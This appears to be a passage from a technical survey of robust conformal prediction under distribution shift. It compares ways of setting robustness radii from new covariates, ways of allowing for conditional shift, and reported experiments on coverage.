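The method can produce a smaller radius when more caution is needed. Suppose one developer validates a model on patients from ten hospitals, and another validates the same model on patients from a single hospital. The first developer's validation set probably contains more regions where the model does badly, so the search will tend to find a larger radius. The second developer will get a smaller radius, although that validation set represents fewer of the patients the model may be used on.

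Conditional shift raises a similar difficulty. The algorithms vary only the distribution of X and keep the distribution of Y given X as it is in the validation data. The resulting ball protects against conditional shifts up to its radius. But the current difference in coverage between young and old patients, for example, gives no indication of how large a future change in medical practice will be.

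The premise is more plausible if the regions reflect how the data have changed. Cauchois et al. suggest time as one natural direction. Someone with three years of validation data could require 90% coverage in every month, and someone with data from several hospitals could require it in each hospital. These shifts already appear in the validation data and are more relevant than a slab in a random direction.

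Other researchers object that a ball around the validation distribution ignores available information. Ai and Ren point out that a user can estimate the covariate shift from the new cases, but cannot identify the change in Y given X without their outcomes. A single ball treats both shifts alike, so it can be too conservative. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, move the centre of the ball instead. They plan routes for robots among moving obstacles, whose behaviour depends on observable conditions such as traffic density. A generative model produces synthetic data for the conditions the robot currently observes, so the robustness set only has to cover the difference between synthetic and real data. In simulations, their method led to fewer safety violations than an earlier one that relied on a fixed calibration set.

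In the running example, the search with δ = 10% chooses a threshold of 2.57 whatever the new cases look like. If their mean is 0.5, the prediction sets cover 96% of outcomes and are wider than necessary. If their mean is 3, and Y still depends on X in the same way, the sets cover only 77%. These two situations can't be told apart from the validation data, but a few dozen unlabeled new cases would be enough to distinguish them.

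## Setting a robustness set from the new covariates

The proposal in *Robust Validation* can be read in two ways. The simpler reading uses the measured divergence as the radius of the robustness set, and the more selective one keeps only distributions that match the averages of the new covariates.

### The measured divergence as a radius

In the running example, the chi-squared divergence between the covariate distributions is 0.284. Putting this into the formula for worst-case coverage gives

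β − √(0.284 β(1 − β)) = 0.9,

and the solution is β = 0.978. The user therefore takes the 97.8% quantile of the validation scores instead of the 90% quantile. With the errors assumed earlier, the threshold rises from 1.73 to 2.59, and the prediction sets cover 96% of the new outcomes.

Under covariate shift the logic is sound, because the scores cannot have shifted further than the covariates, but they have usually shifted much less. Weighting by the true density ratio gives a threshold of 1.97, which a radius of about 0.018 would also have produced. The covariate divergence is sixteen times that radius because it includes every change in x, whether or not the change makes errors more likely.

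An experiment in *Robust Validation* shows the same gap on real data. The researchers fixed the radius at 0.01 for the nine tilted UCI datasets, roughly the median chi-squared divergence that the tilts produced. Average coverage stayed above the 95% target on five datasets, while ordinary conformal prediction fell short. The divergence was between 0.02 and 0.05 for four of the five, but 3.65 for the airfoil data. Using 3.65 as the radius would have required the 99.93% quantile.

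The user also has to estimate the divergence. Suppose the user knows that only the mean of x has changed, and estimates the change from 5,000 validation cases and 1,000 new ones. A 95% upper limit for the shift is then about 0.56 standard deviations, which gives a radius of 0.364 and the 98.1% quantile. Using this upper limit is safer and only slightly more conservative. A classifier-based estimate is riskier because it tends to be too low.

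The method fails when there are many covariates. If ten independent covariates each shift by half a standard deviation, the divergence is 11.2 and the user needs the 99.91% quantile, which leaves four of the 5,000 validation scores above the threshold. With twenty covariates, the divergence is 147, the quantile is 99.993%, and a finite threshold would require about 15,000 validation cases.

### Radii from projections

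Projecting the covariates keeps the measured divergence small but gives only a lower bound on their shift. Suppose the covariate in the running example is one of several independent ones, and the user measures the shift along a direction whose correlation with it is 0.5. The mean appears to move by 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the user sets the radius to 0.064 and takes the 95.3% quantile. Under the true divergence of 0.284, that quantile guarantees only 84% coverage.

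A radius from a projection T(X) is large enough if T captures the whole shift, meaning that the density ratio w(x) depends on x only through T(x). For two normal distributions with the same covariance matrix, there is always a linear projection that captures the whole shift. The output of a perfect classifier that distinguishes new cases from validation cases also captures it, because w is a function of that output. A real classifier's output gives only a lower bound on the radius needed.

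Another sufficient condition seems more useful in high dimensions. Suppose validation cases with the same value of T have the same score distribution, whatever their other covariates. Under covariate shift, new cases with that value of T also have that score distribution. The pair (T, score) has then shifted exactly as far as T alone, so the scores have shifted no further than T. This guarantee holds however much the other covariates have changed.

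If twenty covariates each shift by half a standard deviation but the scores depend on only one of them, projecting the covariates onto that one reduces the radius from 147 to 0.284. The user can look for such a projection, T, by regressing the validation scores on the covariates, and then check whether any covariate still helps to predict the scores once T is known. The check has to cover the spread of the scores as well as their average, and it can miss a weak dependence that would matter under a large shift.

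### The smallest divergence that fits the new averages

The other approach starts from a list of statistics φ(X), such as the covariates themselves or a few projections. Let μ be their averages under P, Σ their covariance matrix under P, and m the new averages minus the validation averages. (Earlier, m was the number of new cases.) A distribution with density ratio w matches the new averages if

E_P[w] = 1 and E_P[(w − 1)(φ − μ)] = m.

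To find the least chi-squared divergence that such a distribution can have, define

t = mᵀΣ⁻¹(φ − μ).

Under P, this quantity has mean 0 and variance mᵀΣ⁻¹m. Multiplying the matching condition by mᵀΣ⁻¹ gives

E_P[(w − 1)t] = mᵀΣ⁻¹m.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the left-hand side is at most E_P[(w − 1)²] times the variance of t. Dividing both sides by mᵀΣ⁻¹m leaves

χ² = E_P[(w − 1)²] ≥ mᵀΣ⁻¹m.

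The two sides are equal when w = 1 + t. This number is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two sets of averages, or the squared distance measured in standard deviations after allowing for correlations.

In the running example, m is 0.5 and Σ is 1, so the least divergence is 0.25, while the true divergence is 0.284. The ratio 1 + x/2 achieves this minimum, but it is negative for some x. Requiring the ratio to be nonnegative raises the minimum to 0.252, and the robustness set is empty for any smaller radius.

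Matching more statistics can raise the minimum but never lower it. Matching the average of x² as well raises it to 0.281, nearly the whole divergence. Correlations between covariates also affect the minimum. In the earlier example, age and blood pressure have a correlation of 0.6, and the new patients are half a standard deviation older on average but have the same average blood pressure. Matching average age alone gives a minimum of 0.25. Matching both averages gives 0.25/(1 − 0.36) = 0.39, because older patients with ordinary blood pressure are less common in the validation data.

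Sampling noise also inflates the estimated minimum. With 5,000 validation cases, 1,000 new cases and 100 statistics, the estimate averages about 0.12 even if the distribution has not shifted.

### The worst-case loss when the averages match

Now suppose the user allows every distribution that matches the new averages and has a chi-squared divergence of at most ρ. To bound the model's average loss over this set, regress the loss L on the statistics in the validation data:

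L = L̄ + b·(φ − μ) + r, with b = Σ⁻¹Cov(φ, L).

Here L̄ is the validation average and r is the residual, which has mean 0, no correlation with φ and standard deviation σ_r. The density ratio splits in a similar way, into w − 1 = t + u, where u has mean 0 and no correlation with φ. Since t and u are uncorrelated, the divergence is mᵀΣ⁻¹m + E_P[u²], and so

E_P[u²] ≤ ρ − mᵀΣ⁻¹m.

Multiplying out, the loss under the new distribution is

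E_P[wL] = L̄ + b·m + E_P[ur].

Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the last term gives the bound

worst-case loss ≤ L̄ + mᵀΣ⁻¹Cov(φ, L) + √(ρ − mᵀΣ⁻¹m) × σ_r.

The middle term is the correction from reweighting to match the averages. The last term is a margin for whatever the averages don't determine, and its size depends on how much of the radius the matching uses.

Suppose a model has an error rate of 0.10 on the validation set, so the standard deviation of its error indicator is 0.3. The single standardised statistic has a correlation of 0.2 with the error, and its average has risen by 0.5, so the correction is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03. With ρ = 0.5, the remaining divergence is 0.25, and its square root is 0.5. The residual standard deviation is 0.3 × √(1 − 0.2²) = 0.294. The bound is therefore 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.294 = 0.277. Without matching, the bound would be 0.10 + √0.5 × 0.3 = 0.312.

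The table shows the bound for other radii.

| Radius ρ | Bound with the average matched | Bound without matching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.130 | 0.250 |
| 0.284 | 0.184 | 0.260 |
| 0.5 | 0.277 | 0.312 |
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.771 | 0.771 |

Matching helps most when the radius is only a little above the minimum. With a large radius it has almost no effect, because the worst-case distribution can match one average using little of the radius and still concentrate on the model's errors. With no limit on the radius, the worst-case error rate is usually 100%, since a set of misclassified cases can have the right average too. *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules* (Mo, Qi and Liu, 2020) makes the same criticism of an earlier method that defined its set by moment conditions alone.

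The bound allows w to depend on Y as well as X, so it also covers conditional shifts within the radius. A user who assumes covariate shift can replace L with the expected loss at each x, which varies less. If the local error rate has a standard deviation of 0.1, the residual standard deviation falls from 0.294 to 0.08, and the bound at ρ = 0.5 falls from 0.277 to 0.17. If the expected loss is exactly linear in the statistics, the margin is zero and the bound doesn't depend on the radius.

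### Prediction sets from matched averages

The same bound works for coverage if L is 1 when the prediction set misses the outcome and 0 otherwise. The user computes the bound for each threshold and takes the lowest threshold at which the bound is at most 10%. The table compares the results in the running example, with ρ = 0.284 for all three robustness sets.

| How the user sets the threshold | Threshold | Coverage of new cases |
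|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 1.73 | 86% |
| Weighting by the true density ratio | 1.97 | 90% |
| Robustness set, averages of x and x² matched | 2.05 | 91% |
| Robustness set, average of x matched | 2.23 | 93% |
| Robustness set, nothing matched | 2.59 | 96% |

Matching a single average removes more than half of the unnecessary width, and matching a second removes most of the rest. This is the best case for the 2020 proposal, because the user here knows the true divergence. With both averages matched, the minimum divergence is 0.281 and the true divergence is 0.284, a difference far smaller than any realistic estimation error. If the user takes the upper limit of 0.364 as the radius and matches only the average of x, the threshold is 2.44, compared with 2.68 without matching.

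The new averages m are also estimates, so a cautious user can let m vary over a confidence region and take the highest bound. The calculation above treats Σ, the covariances and the validation miss rate as exact, and a full coverage theorem would have to account for errors in these too.

### Matching the whole covariate distribution

A user who has the new cases themselves can require every distribution in the set to match those cases' entire covariate distribution. Early work used unlabelled cases more loosely. In *Semi-supervised Learning Based on Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Blanchet and Kang (2017) let the worst-case distribution put weight only on the labelled cases and on copies of the unlabelled cases, one for each possible label. This excludes unobserved covariate values, but the worst-case distribution can still mix the observed values in unrealistic proportions. Blanchet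 and Kang chose the set's radius by cross-validation.

In *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning*, Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019) also fixed the proportions. They were training classifiers to do well on the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball around the labelled data, and found that a ball large enough to contain the true distribution made the classifiers useless. In one example, they trained a logistic regression on 20 labelled cases from a breast cancer dataset. It performed best when the ball's radius was about 1% of the distance to the test data. Well before the radius reached that distance, the classifier gave every patient a 50% probability of each class.

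Their robustness set contains the distributions that meet three conditions:

- They lie within Wasserstein distance ε of the labelled data.
- Their covariates have the same distribution as the unlabelled data.
- The share of each label k lies between a lower limit l_k and an upper limit h_k.

Finding the worst distribution in this set is an infinite-dimensional problem when the covariates are continuous, but it has an equivalent dual problem with finitely many unknowns. Let z_1 to z_n be the labelled cases, c the cost of moving one case to another, and ℓ(x, k) the loss at covariates x if the label is k. The worst-case loss is the minimum of

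γε + (1/n) Σ_i β_i + Σ_k (λ_k h_k − κ_k l_k) + E_Q[max over i and k of {ℓ(X, k) − γc((X, k), z_i) − β_i − λ_k + κ_k}]

over any β_i and any nonnegative γ, λ_k and κ_k. The unknown γ is the price of moving cases, each β_i belongs to one labelled case, and λ_k and κ_k enforce the limits on the label shares. For each unlabelled case, the maximum selects the most harmful label and the labelled case to move from, after subtracting the cost of the move.

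The average in this formula is over the unlabelled covariates, so the computer can minimise it by sampling a few of them at a time. Any permitted values of the unknowns give a valid upper bound, apart from an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of unlabelled cases, so the user can stop the optimisation early and still have a valid bound. The main drawback is that each step has to search all the labelled cases.

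As with matched averages, the set is empty if the radius is too small. The user can detect this because the dual objective then falls without limit. As the radius grew past the minimum, performance on test data stayed flat at first, and then the classifier's confidence collapsed. Frogner and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the largest radius at which the classifier is still reasonably confident, for example with a median confidence of 0.7 on the unlabelled cases.

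The researchers tested the method on 14 real datasets, with up to 1,000 labelled cases. For each sample, they set ε to the actual distance between the labelled data and the full dataset. The ordinary Wasserstein ball gave no useful guarantee at any sample size on 13 of the 14 datasets. Adding the unlabelled data made the guarantee informative on every dataset, at sample sizes where the ordinary ball gave none. This held whether they supplied the exact label shares or only 95% confidence intervals from the labelled data, although exact shares could give much better guarantees when there were few labelled cases.

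These results show how much unlabelled covariates can shrink a robustness set, but they don't test deployment shift. The labelled cases were a random sample from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones, so the distance came from having few labels. Under a real shift, the label shares in the validation data may no longer apply. A user also couldn't compute ε as the researchers did, because they used the full dataset's labels.

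### Tuning robust treatment rules on target data

Medical statisticians face a related problem when they use a trial to develop a rule for which patients to treat, then apply it to a different population. Mo and colleagues choose the rule that does best under the worst covariate distribution in a set. In their main version, they require the average of w² under P to be at most c², so the set is a chi-squared ball of radius c² − 1 that allows only covariate shifts.

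In their illustration, patients have two covariates, with means of (0, 0) in the training population and (1.47, 1.96) in the new one. Here c is 20, so the radius is 399. A rule's value is the average outcome from following it minus the average outcome from doing the opposite. In the new population, the ordinary linear rule has a value of 0.29, the robust rule 4.82 and the best possible linear rule 5.31. In the training population, the robust rule has a value of 0.63, lower than the ordinary rule's 1.00.

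Because a large radius can do harm, they compute a rule for each of many radii and use a small sample from the new population to choose among them. If the sample contains treatments and outcomes from a randomised trial, they can estimate each rule's value directly. With c fixed at 20, the robust rule ranged from 37 percentage points worse than the best linear rule to 85 points better, depending on the shift. When they tuned c on 50 trial patients, it ranged from 2 points worse to 82 points better.

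If the sample contains only covariates, they estimate the treatment effect at each x from the training data. For each rule, they then average this effect over the new patients, reversing its sign for patients the rule would not treat. This can work better than using a small trial because it adds less noise, but only if the effect at each x has stayed the same. If it has changed, the estimated values of the rules are biased.

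Tuning finds a radius that appears to work well on Q, but that radius may be too small to include Q. Tuning therefore improves the rule without providing a worst-case guarantee. The equivalent in conformal prediction would be to raise the threshold until the modeled miss probability, averaged over the new cases, falls to 10%.

Li, Li and Luedtke (2020), in *Discussion of Kallus (2020) and Mo, Qi, and Liu (2020)*, object that a set centred on the training data can be too conservative if the shift is large. Their example has one covariate with the values 0, 1 and 2, equally common in the training data. In the new population, 90% of cases have the value 1 and 5% have each of the others. The smallest ball around the training distribution that includes this population also includes two other populations, one with 90% of cases at 0 and one with 90% at 2. Even a small sample of new covariates would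 rule out both.

They suggest centring the set on the new covariates instead, with a radius that reflects only sampling error. They do not settle how to choose the radius, but mention a confidence set for the new covariate distribution as one possibility. Matching the share of cases at 1 would also exclude the two irrelevant populations. Li and colleagues agree, though, that a ball around the training data is natural if the same rule has to work at several hospitals.

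### Combining two centres

*Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kepplinger and Vidyashankar, 2026) uses a robustness set that contains only the distributions lying in both of two balls. One ball is centred on the labelled distribution P, and the other on a distribution that combines the new covariates with the relation between X and Y in the labelled data.

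If both balls use the KL divergence, the worst-case problem is in general equivalent to one with a single ball whose centre lies between the original two centres. Weighting the labelled cases in proportion to w^α gives this new centre. The two radii and the loss determine α, which ranges from 0 (no weighting) to 1 (full weighting). Statisticians had long used such flattened weights to reduce variance. If both balls use squared Hellinger distance instead, the weights are proportional to ((1 − α) + α√w)².

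In the example with twenty shifted covariates, flattening the weights with α = 0.5 raises the effective sample size from 34 to about 1,430. But the weighted means then move only half as far as they should, and the robustness margin has to cover the other half. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar prove bounds on the new loss that include both this remaining distance and the effective sample size. Their bounds require a bounded density ratio, and the ratio in the running example is unbounded.

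### Coverage bounds from the scores of every possible label

For a classifier, the new covariates provide more information about the scores than a divergence does. The true label of a new case is unknown, but the user can compute the score of every possible label, and the true label's score must be one of these. Correia and Louizos use this to bound the change in coverage without estimating a density ratio.

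Let F_P be the cumulative distribution of the validation scores. Taking the smallest possible score of each new case gives a curve F_low that lies on or above the true cumulative curve, and taking the largest gives a curve F_high that lies on or below it. If p(s) is the density of the validation scores, the average change in coverage over all target levels from 0 to 100% is at most

½ ∫ p(s) (|F_P(s) − F_high(s)| + |F_P(s) − F_low(s)| + F_low(s) − F_high(s)) ds.

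All the score distributions between the two curves form a robustness set built entirely from the new covariates. Apart from sampling error, this set contains the true score distribution under any kind of shift. But it is far too large to use directly. To guarantee 90% coverage for every distribution in it, the user would have to set the threshold at the 90% quantile of the largest scores, and 90% of the prediction sets would then contain every label.

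Correia and Louizos instead weight the validation cases to make the bound as small as possible. They also try a narrower pair of curves, one from labels drawn at random and the other from labels drawn according to the model's probabilities. The true curve usually lay between these two in their experiments, but it isn't guaranteed to.

They tested the method on iWildCam and on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with 15 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity. They used 300 labelled validation cases and 300 unlabelled new cases. The table gives average coverage in percent, for a target of 90%.

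| Method | iWildCam | ImageNet-C, mildest | ImageNet-C, medium | ImageNet-C, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 79.6 | 78.7 | 58.7 | 29.8 |
| Estimated density ratio | 80.3 | 84.0 | 71.7 | 48.2 |
| Weights from smallest and largest scores | 85.2 | 92.7 | 89.4 | 74.7 |
| Weights from random and model-drawn labels | 88.2 | 94.8 | 93.5 | 84.0 |

Both versions did much better than estimated density ratios. Coverage was similar when the researchers also changed how common each class was. But the method has no coverage guarantee, and it can overcorrect. For the mildest corruptions, the last method's prediction sets contained 29 classes on average, while sets based on labelled new cases contained 11. If there is little or no shift, leaving the scores unweighted may be better, so Correia and Louizos advise testing for a shift first.

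### Which parts of the proposal exist

Several researchers have built robustness sets from new covariates, but mainly to train models. Frogner and colleagues fix the whole covariate distribution, and Kepplinger and Vidyashankar limit the distance from it. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar also describe a method by Awad and Atia that uses an MMD ball around reweighted training data. A method by Taskesen and colleagues comes closest to matching statistics. It intersects two regions around the means and covariances of the old and new data, but it requires labelled cases from both.

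*Targeted Optimal Treatment Regime Learning Using Summary Statistics* (2022) learns treatment rules for a population known only through published summary statistics, such as means, variances or quantiles. It assumes that the expected outcome, given a patient's covariates and treatment, is the same in that population as in the source population.

None of these works derives prediction sets from matched covariate averages and proves their coverage in finite samples. The bounds above give a large-sample version of this result for the chi-squared divergence, but someone would still have to account for the sampling errors and find a reliable way to choose the statistics.

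The radius is harder to set. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) builds its set from the new covariates but leaves both radii as tuning parameters. According to *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025), existing methods for distributional robustness generally assume that the robustness set is known. Matched averages give a minimum radius, mᵀΣ⁻¹m, but no maximum. Past data could help to set a maximum. For each past change, a hospital with several years of records can subtract the minimum from a fuller estimate of the divergence, then add the largest difference to today's minimum.

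Even a good estimate of the covariate divergence limits only the covariate part of the shift. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar let the relation between X and Y change within the second ball, but they point out that we cannot confirm from the new covariates alone that the true distribution lies inside the set.

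## Allowing for change in the outcome given the covariates

The relation between the outcome and the covariates can change severely even if the covariates themselves look exactly the same.

### Two hospitals with the same covariates

Suppose a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome and is wrong for 10% of validation cases. At one new hospital, nothing has changed. At another, the covariates have the same distribution but every outcome is reversed, perhaps because someone swapped the codes for "yes" and "no". The model is wrong for 10% of patients at the first hospital and 90% at the second.

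A user without outcomes cannot tell the two hospitals apart, because the density ratio of the covariates is 1 at both and any test or weighted average has the same distribution of results. Suppose a procedure gives an upper limit on the error rate that is correct 95% of the time, whatever the new population. At the second hospital, the limit must be at least 90% in 95% of samples. The procedure's data have the same distribution at the first hospital, so its limits must be equally high there, although the true error rate is 10%. If the procedure must also cover a hospital where the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, the limit rises to 100%, and more covariate data would not lower it.

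Comparing covariates also cannot detect smaller changes. If a new laboratory cut-off reverses 5% of the outcomes at random, the error rate rises from 10% to 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14%. To rule out such changes, the user needs outcomes from the new population or some reason to believe that the relation between the covariates and the outcome has stayed much the same.

### How common conditional shift is

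In tabular data about people, conditional shift seems to cause most of the large losses in accuracy. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called WhyShift from US census data and traffic records. They examined 169 pairs of populations, such as two states, where a model trained on one lost more than eight percentage points of accuracy on the other. Using outcomes from both populations, they divided each loss into a part due to change in the covariates and a part due to change in the outcome given the covariates. Conditional shift accounted for more than half of the loss in 87% of the pairs, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%.

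The table shows some of their examples, including one with a smaller loss.

| Data | Change of population | Loss of accuracy | Share due to conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journeys | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
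| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |

These figures are for shifts that did serious damage, so they do not show how common conditional shift is among all deployments. Liu and colleagues found that in five older benchmarks comparing demographic groups, the relation between covariates and outcome mostly carried over from the largest group to the smallest.

They suspect that missing variables are the main cause. Two people with the same job and education may earn different amounts in California and Puerto Rico because the local economies differ, and the census columns do not include that information. Images and text are probably less vulnerable, since people usually assign the labels by looking at the same input the model receives. If the user can identify and record the missing variable, conditional shift may become covariate shift, as it did with the contrast dose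 in the tumour example.

### Predicting the conditional shift from the covariate shift

The covariates cannot reveal a conditional shift, but past data can show whether conditional shifts tend to be similar in size to covariate shifts. Replication projects can provide such data because many sites run the same experiment and record both covariates and outcomes. *Beyond reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2025) uses replication projects from the social sciences to study how well results carry over from one site to another. The 2024 preprint covers 680 studies at 65 sites.

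Correcting for differences in the covariates did not restore the coverage of the confidence intervals, so something else had also changed between sites. But once the researchers standardised both shifts, and only then, the size of the covariate shift usually set a limit on the size of the remaining shift.

For k covariates, the measure of covariate shift is the root mean square of the standardised mean differences:

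M_X = √((1/k) Σ_j ((E_Q[X_j] − E_P[X_j]) / sd(X_j))²).

For the conditional shift, let μ(x) be the average outcome at covariates x in the original population. Weighting by the density ratio predicts that the new average outcome will be E_Q[μ(X)]. The measure divides the error of this prediction by σ, the standard deviation of the residual Y − μ(X):

M_Y|X = (E_Q[Y] − E_Q[μ(X)]) / σ.

For a treatment effect, each participant's contribution to the estimated effect replaces Y. Dividing by σ matters because a two-point difference is large if outcomes hardly vary among people with the same covariates and small if they vary a lot.

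In most comparisons, the ratio of M_Y|X to M_X lay between −1 and 1. A user can therefore extend the interval around the weighted estimate by M_X × σ on each side, in addition to the usual margin for sampling error. In *Beyond Reweighting*, intervals of this kind reached 95% coverage in most cases and were much narrower than intervals that allowed for a worst-case shift. The journal version keeps both main findings, that shifts in unobserved variables are common and that shifts in the observed covariates can predict them.

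Suppose four covariates have shifted by 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.2 standard deviations. Then

M_X = √((0.01 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/4) = 0.15,

and the allowance for a mean outcome is 0.15 residual standard deviations. If the outcome is blood pressure, the weighted average is 130 and σ is 12, the allowance is 1.8. The new average should lie between 128.2 and 131.8, before allowing for sampling error.

### The random-shift model

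Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, unrelated changes affect the covariates and the outcome alike. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026) set out a version of it in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*. They divide all possible combinations of X and Y into m regions that are equally likely under one distribution. To get the other distribution, they multiply the probability of each region by an independent random weight W with mean 1, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

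Let h be any function of X and Y, and h_j its average in region j. The change in the overall average of h is approximately

(1/m) Σ_j (W_j − 1)(h_j − E_P[h]).

If there are many small regions, the change in the mean of h is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance δ² Var(h), where δ² = Var(W)/m. Because δ is the same for every function h, the mean of a covariate and the mean of the residual Y − μ(X) each typically move by about δ of their own standard deviations. We can therefore estimate δ from the covariates, and so how far the outcome has probably moved.

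*Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (2024) points out that the average outcome at a given x also shifts at random under this model, so estimates and confidence intervals have to account for that shift.

The model implies that the two measures are similar in size, but not that one limits the other. If the covariates are uncorrelated and sampling error is negligible, M_Y|X/M_X follows a t distribution with k degrees of freedom. With four covariates, this ratio lies between −1 and 1 only 63% of the time. Covering it 95% of the time takes a range from −2.8 to 2.8, which would raise the allowance in the example from 0.15 to 0.42 residual standard deviations. The limit of 1 is therefore an observation about these replications, and a user who relies on the model alone should allow for more.

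Jin and colleagues also note that the replications were well controlled and that the sites did not deliberately change whom they recruited. Deliberate recruitment can make the covariate shift a poor guide to the change in the outcome given the covariates. A clinic that starts admitting only patients over 70 will have a large covariate shift, but the outcome at each age may not change. A survey that uses quotas to match the validation data on age and sex will have almost no covariate shift on those two, even if its respondents differ greatly in other ways. At the hospital with reversed outcomes, both M_X and the allowance are zero.

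M_X also depends on which covariates the user includes. Adding twelve covariates that have not shifted to the four in the example halves M_X to 0.075. If all sixteen could have shifted, the lower value is good evidence that δ is small. If the study design held the twelve fixed, they provide no evidence about δ and the user should leave them out.

### Evidence from prediction tasks

Zhang and Rothenhäusler checked whether data for prediction tasks fit the random-shift model. They transformed the covariates and the outcome into uncorrelated variables with variance 1 and compared the means of these variables between populations. Without a shift, the differences should follow a normal curve whose width depends only on the sample sizes. Under the random-shift model, the normal curve should be wider.

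Daily sales at ten stores largely fitted the model. In a US health survey that measures lead in people's blood, some pairs of years, such as 2001 and 2005, showed hardly any shift. Years further apart, such as 1999 and 2017, differed in a way that did not fit a normal curve. Medicare payments to hospitals in California and the Midwest only partly fitted the model, departing from it in the tails. Zhang and Rothenhäusler suggest that some shifts combine random changes with a more systematic one.

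They also used the model to adapt predictors to a new population. Their method, SAGE, takes subgroup averages from that population, including the average outcome, and adjusts the predictor's parameters towards them. The adjustment is larger if the estimated shift is large and smaller if the averages come from few people. For lead levels in survey years at least ten years apart, SAGE reduced the mean squared error from 0.107 to 0.074 using averages from 800 people, while entropy balancing reduced it to 0.087. With averages from ten people, the error was 0.085 for SAGE and 0.095 for entropy balancing.

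This shows that the model can be useful even where it fits imperfectly. It does not test whether covariate shift limits conditional shift in prediction tasks, because the comparison mixes covariates with outcomes and SAGE requires average outcomes from the new population. Someone with labelled data from several past periods could test this by computing M_X and M_Y|X for each pair of periods. Whether their ratio was usually below 0.5 or often above 3, the result would be a better guide than a limit from social science experiments.

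### Weighting for the covariates and taking a worst case for the rest

Ai and Ren combine weighted conformal prediction with an f-divergence ball around only the distribution of Y given X. Their robustness set allows any covariate distribution for which a density ratio exists, and requires that

D_f(Q_{Y|X=x} ‖ P_{Y|X=x}) ≤ ρ

at almost every x. The procedure is:

1. Estimate the density ratio w(x), for instance with a classifier, on data kept apart from the validation scores.
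2. Choose the radius ρ for the conditional shift.
3. Find the quantile level that keeps worst-case coverage at 1 − α, using the same function g as for a ball around the joint distribution.
4. Take the weighted quantile of the validation scores at that level as the threshold.

With ρ = 0 this is ordinary weighted conformal prediction, and if all the weights are 1 it is the method of *Robust Validation*.

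If w is known and the ball is chi-squared or KL, coverage is at least 1 − α for every distribution in the set. Fix a threshold and let c(x) be the local coverage before any conditional shift. By the two-outcome argument, a conditional shift within the radius cannot lower coverage at x below g(c(x)). Since g is convex, the average of g(c(X)) over the new cases is at least g of the average of c(X). Weighting makes the average of c(X) at least as high as the level from step 3, which was chosen so that g gives 1 − α.

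The same reasoning works if the divergence exceeds ρ at some x, as long as its average over the new cases is at most ρ, because g is jointly convex in the radius and the coverage. A hospital can therefore tolerate a large change in the relation between covariates and outcome for a small group of patients if that relation is stable for the others.

In the running example, if the conditional distribution may shift by a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, the weighted 92.6% quantile is enough. A single ball around the joint distribution must also include the covariate shift. The density ratio of (X, Y) is the product of the covariate and conditional ratios, so 1 plus the joint divergence can be as large as 1.284 × 1.01 = 1.297, and the ball needs a radius of 0.297. The table uses the same normal errors as before.

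| Method | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Weighting only | 1.97 |
| Weighting, with a conditional radius of 0.01 | 2.17 |
| One joint ball with a radius of 0.297 | 2.6 |

Allowing for the conditional shift makes the intervals about 10% wider than weighting alone, while the joint ball makes them about 32% wider.

Errors in the estimated weights still reduce coverage, slightly more than they would without allowing for the worst case. At ρ = 0.01, the bound on the loss of coverage is 16% larger than Lei and Candès's bound. Ai and Ren also offer a doubly robust version.

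### Experiments with separate and joint shifts

Ai and Ren first simulated data with 50 covariates and an outcome that depended on ten of them. They moved the means of two covariates in opposite directions by 0.1, 0.5 or 0.8 standard deviations. They also made large errors 59% more common in the new population, a change with a KL divergence of 0.01. Even a perfect model's 90% intervals would then cover only about 86% of new outcomes.

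Neither ordinary nor weighted conformal prediction reached 90% coverage. Ai and Ren's method covered almost exactly 90% when ρ was set to the true value, and stayed reasonably close when ρ was larger. With the joint ball, coverage was too high and the intervals were often infinite. For the KL divergence, the joint radius is the covariate divergence plus the average conditional divergence. In the hardest setting this is 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65, which requires the 99.994% quantile, but only 1,000 scores were available.

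They then ran three experiments on real data, with a coverage target of 80%:

- **Students:** They used the covariates of 10,391 students to predict how untreated students would have done after a lesson on learning mindsets. The outcomes were simulated, and removing two covariates created a conditional shift.
- **Income:** They used census data from New York to predict whether people in South Dakota earned more than $50,000.
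- **Headlines:** They used 811 participants in a study of COVID-19 misinformation to predict how willing 1,583 participants in a replication would be to share headlines.

In every case, ordinary and weighted conformal prediction covered too little, the joint ball covered far too much, and Ai and Ren's method came close to the target for a wide range of ρ. Weighting did help with income and headlines.

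The comparison puts the joint ball at a disadvantage, because Ai and Ren set its radius to ρ plus the estimated divergence of the covariates, and the scores may have shifted much less than the covariates did. Choosing the radius with the search in *Robust Validation* might have given narrower sets, but without a guarantee for these shifts. A joint ball can also be used when there are too many covariates to estimate the weights, or when the new cases have not yet arrived.

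### Choosing the conditional radius

The separate approach requires only a smaller radius ρ, but the new covariates can't be used to estimate it directly. Ai and Ren suggest estimating an upper limit from a few labelled new cases. If there are none, they suggest computing the prediction sets for several values of ρ and letting the user weigh robustness against width.

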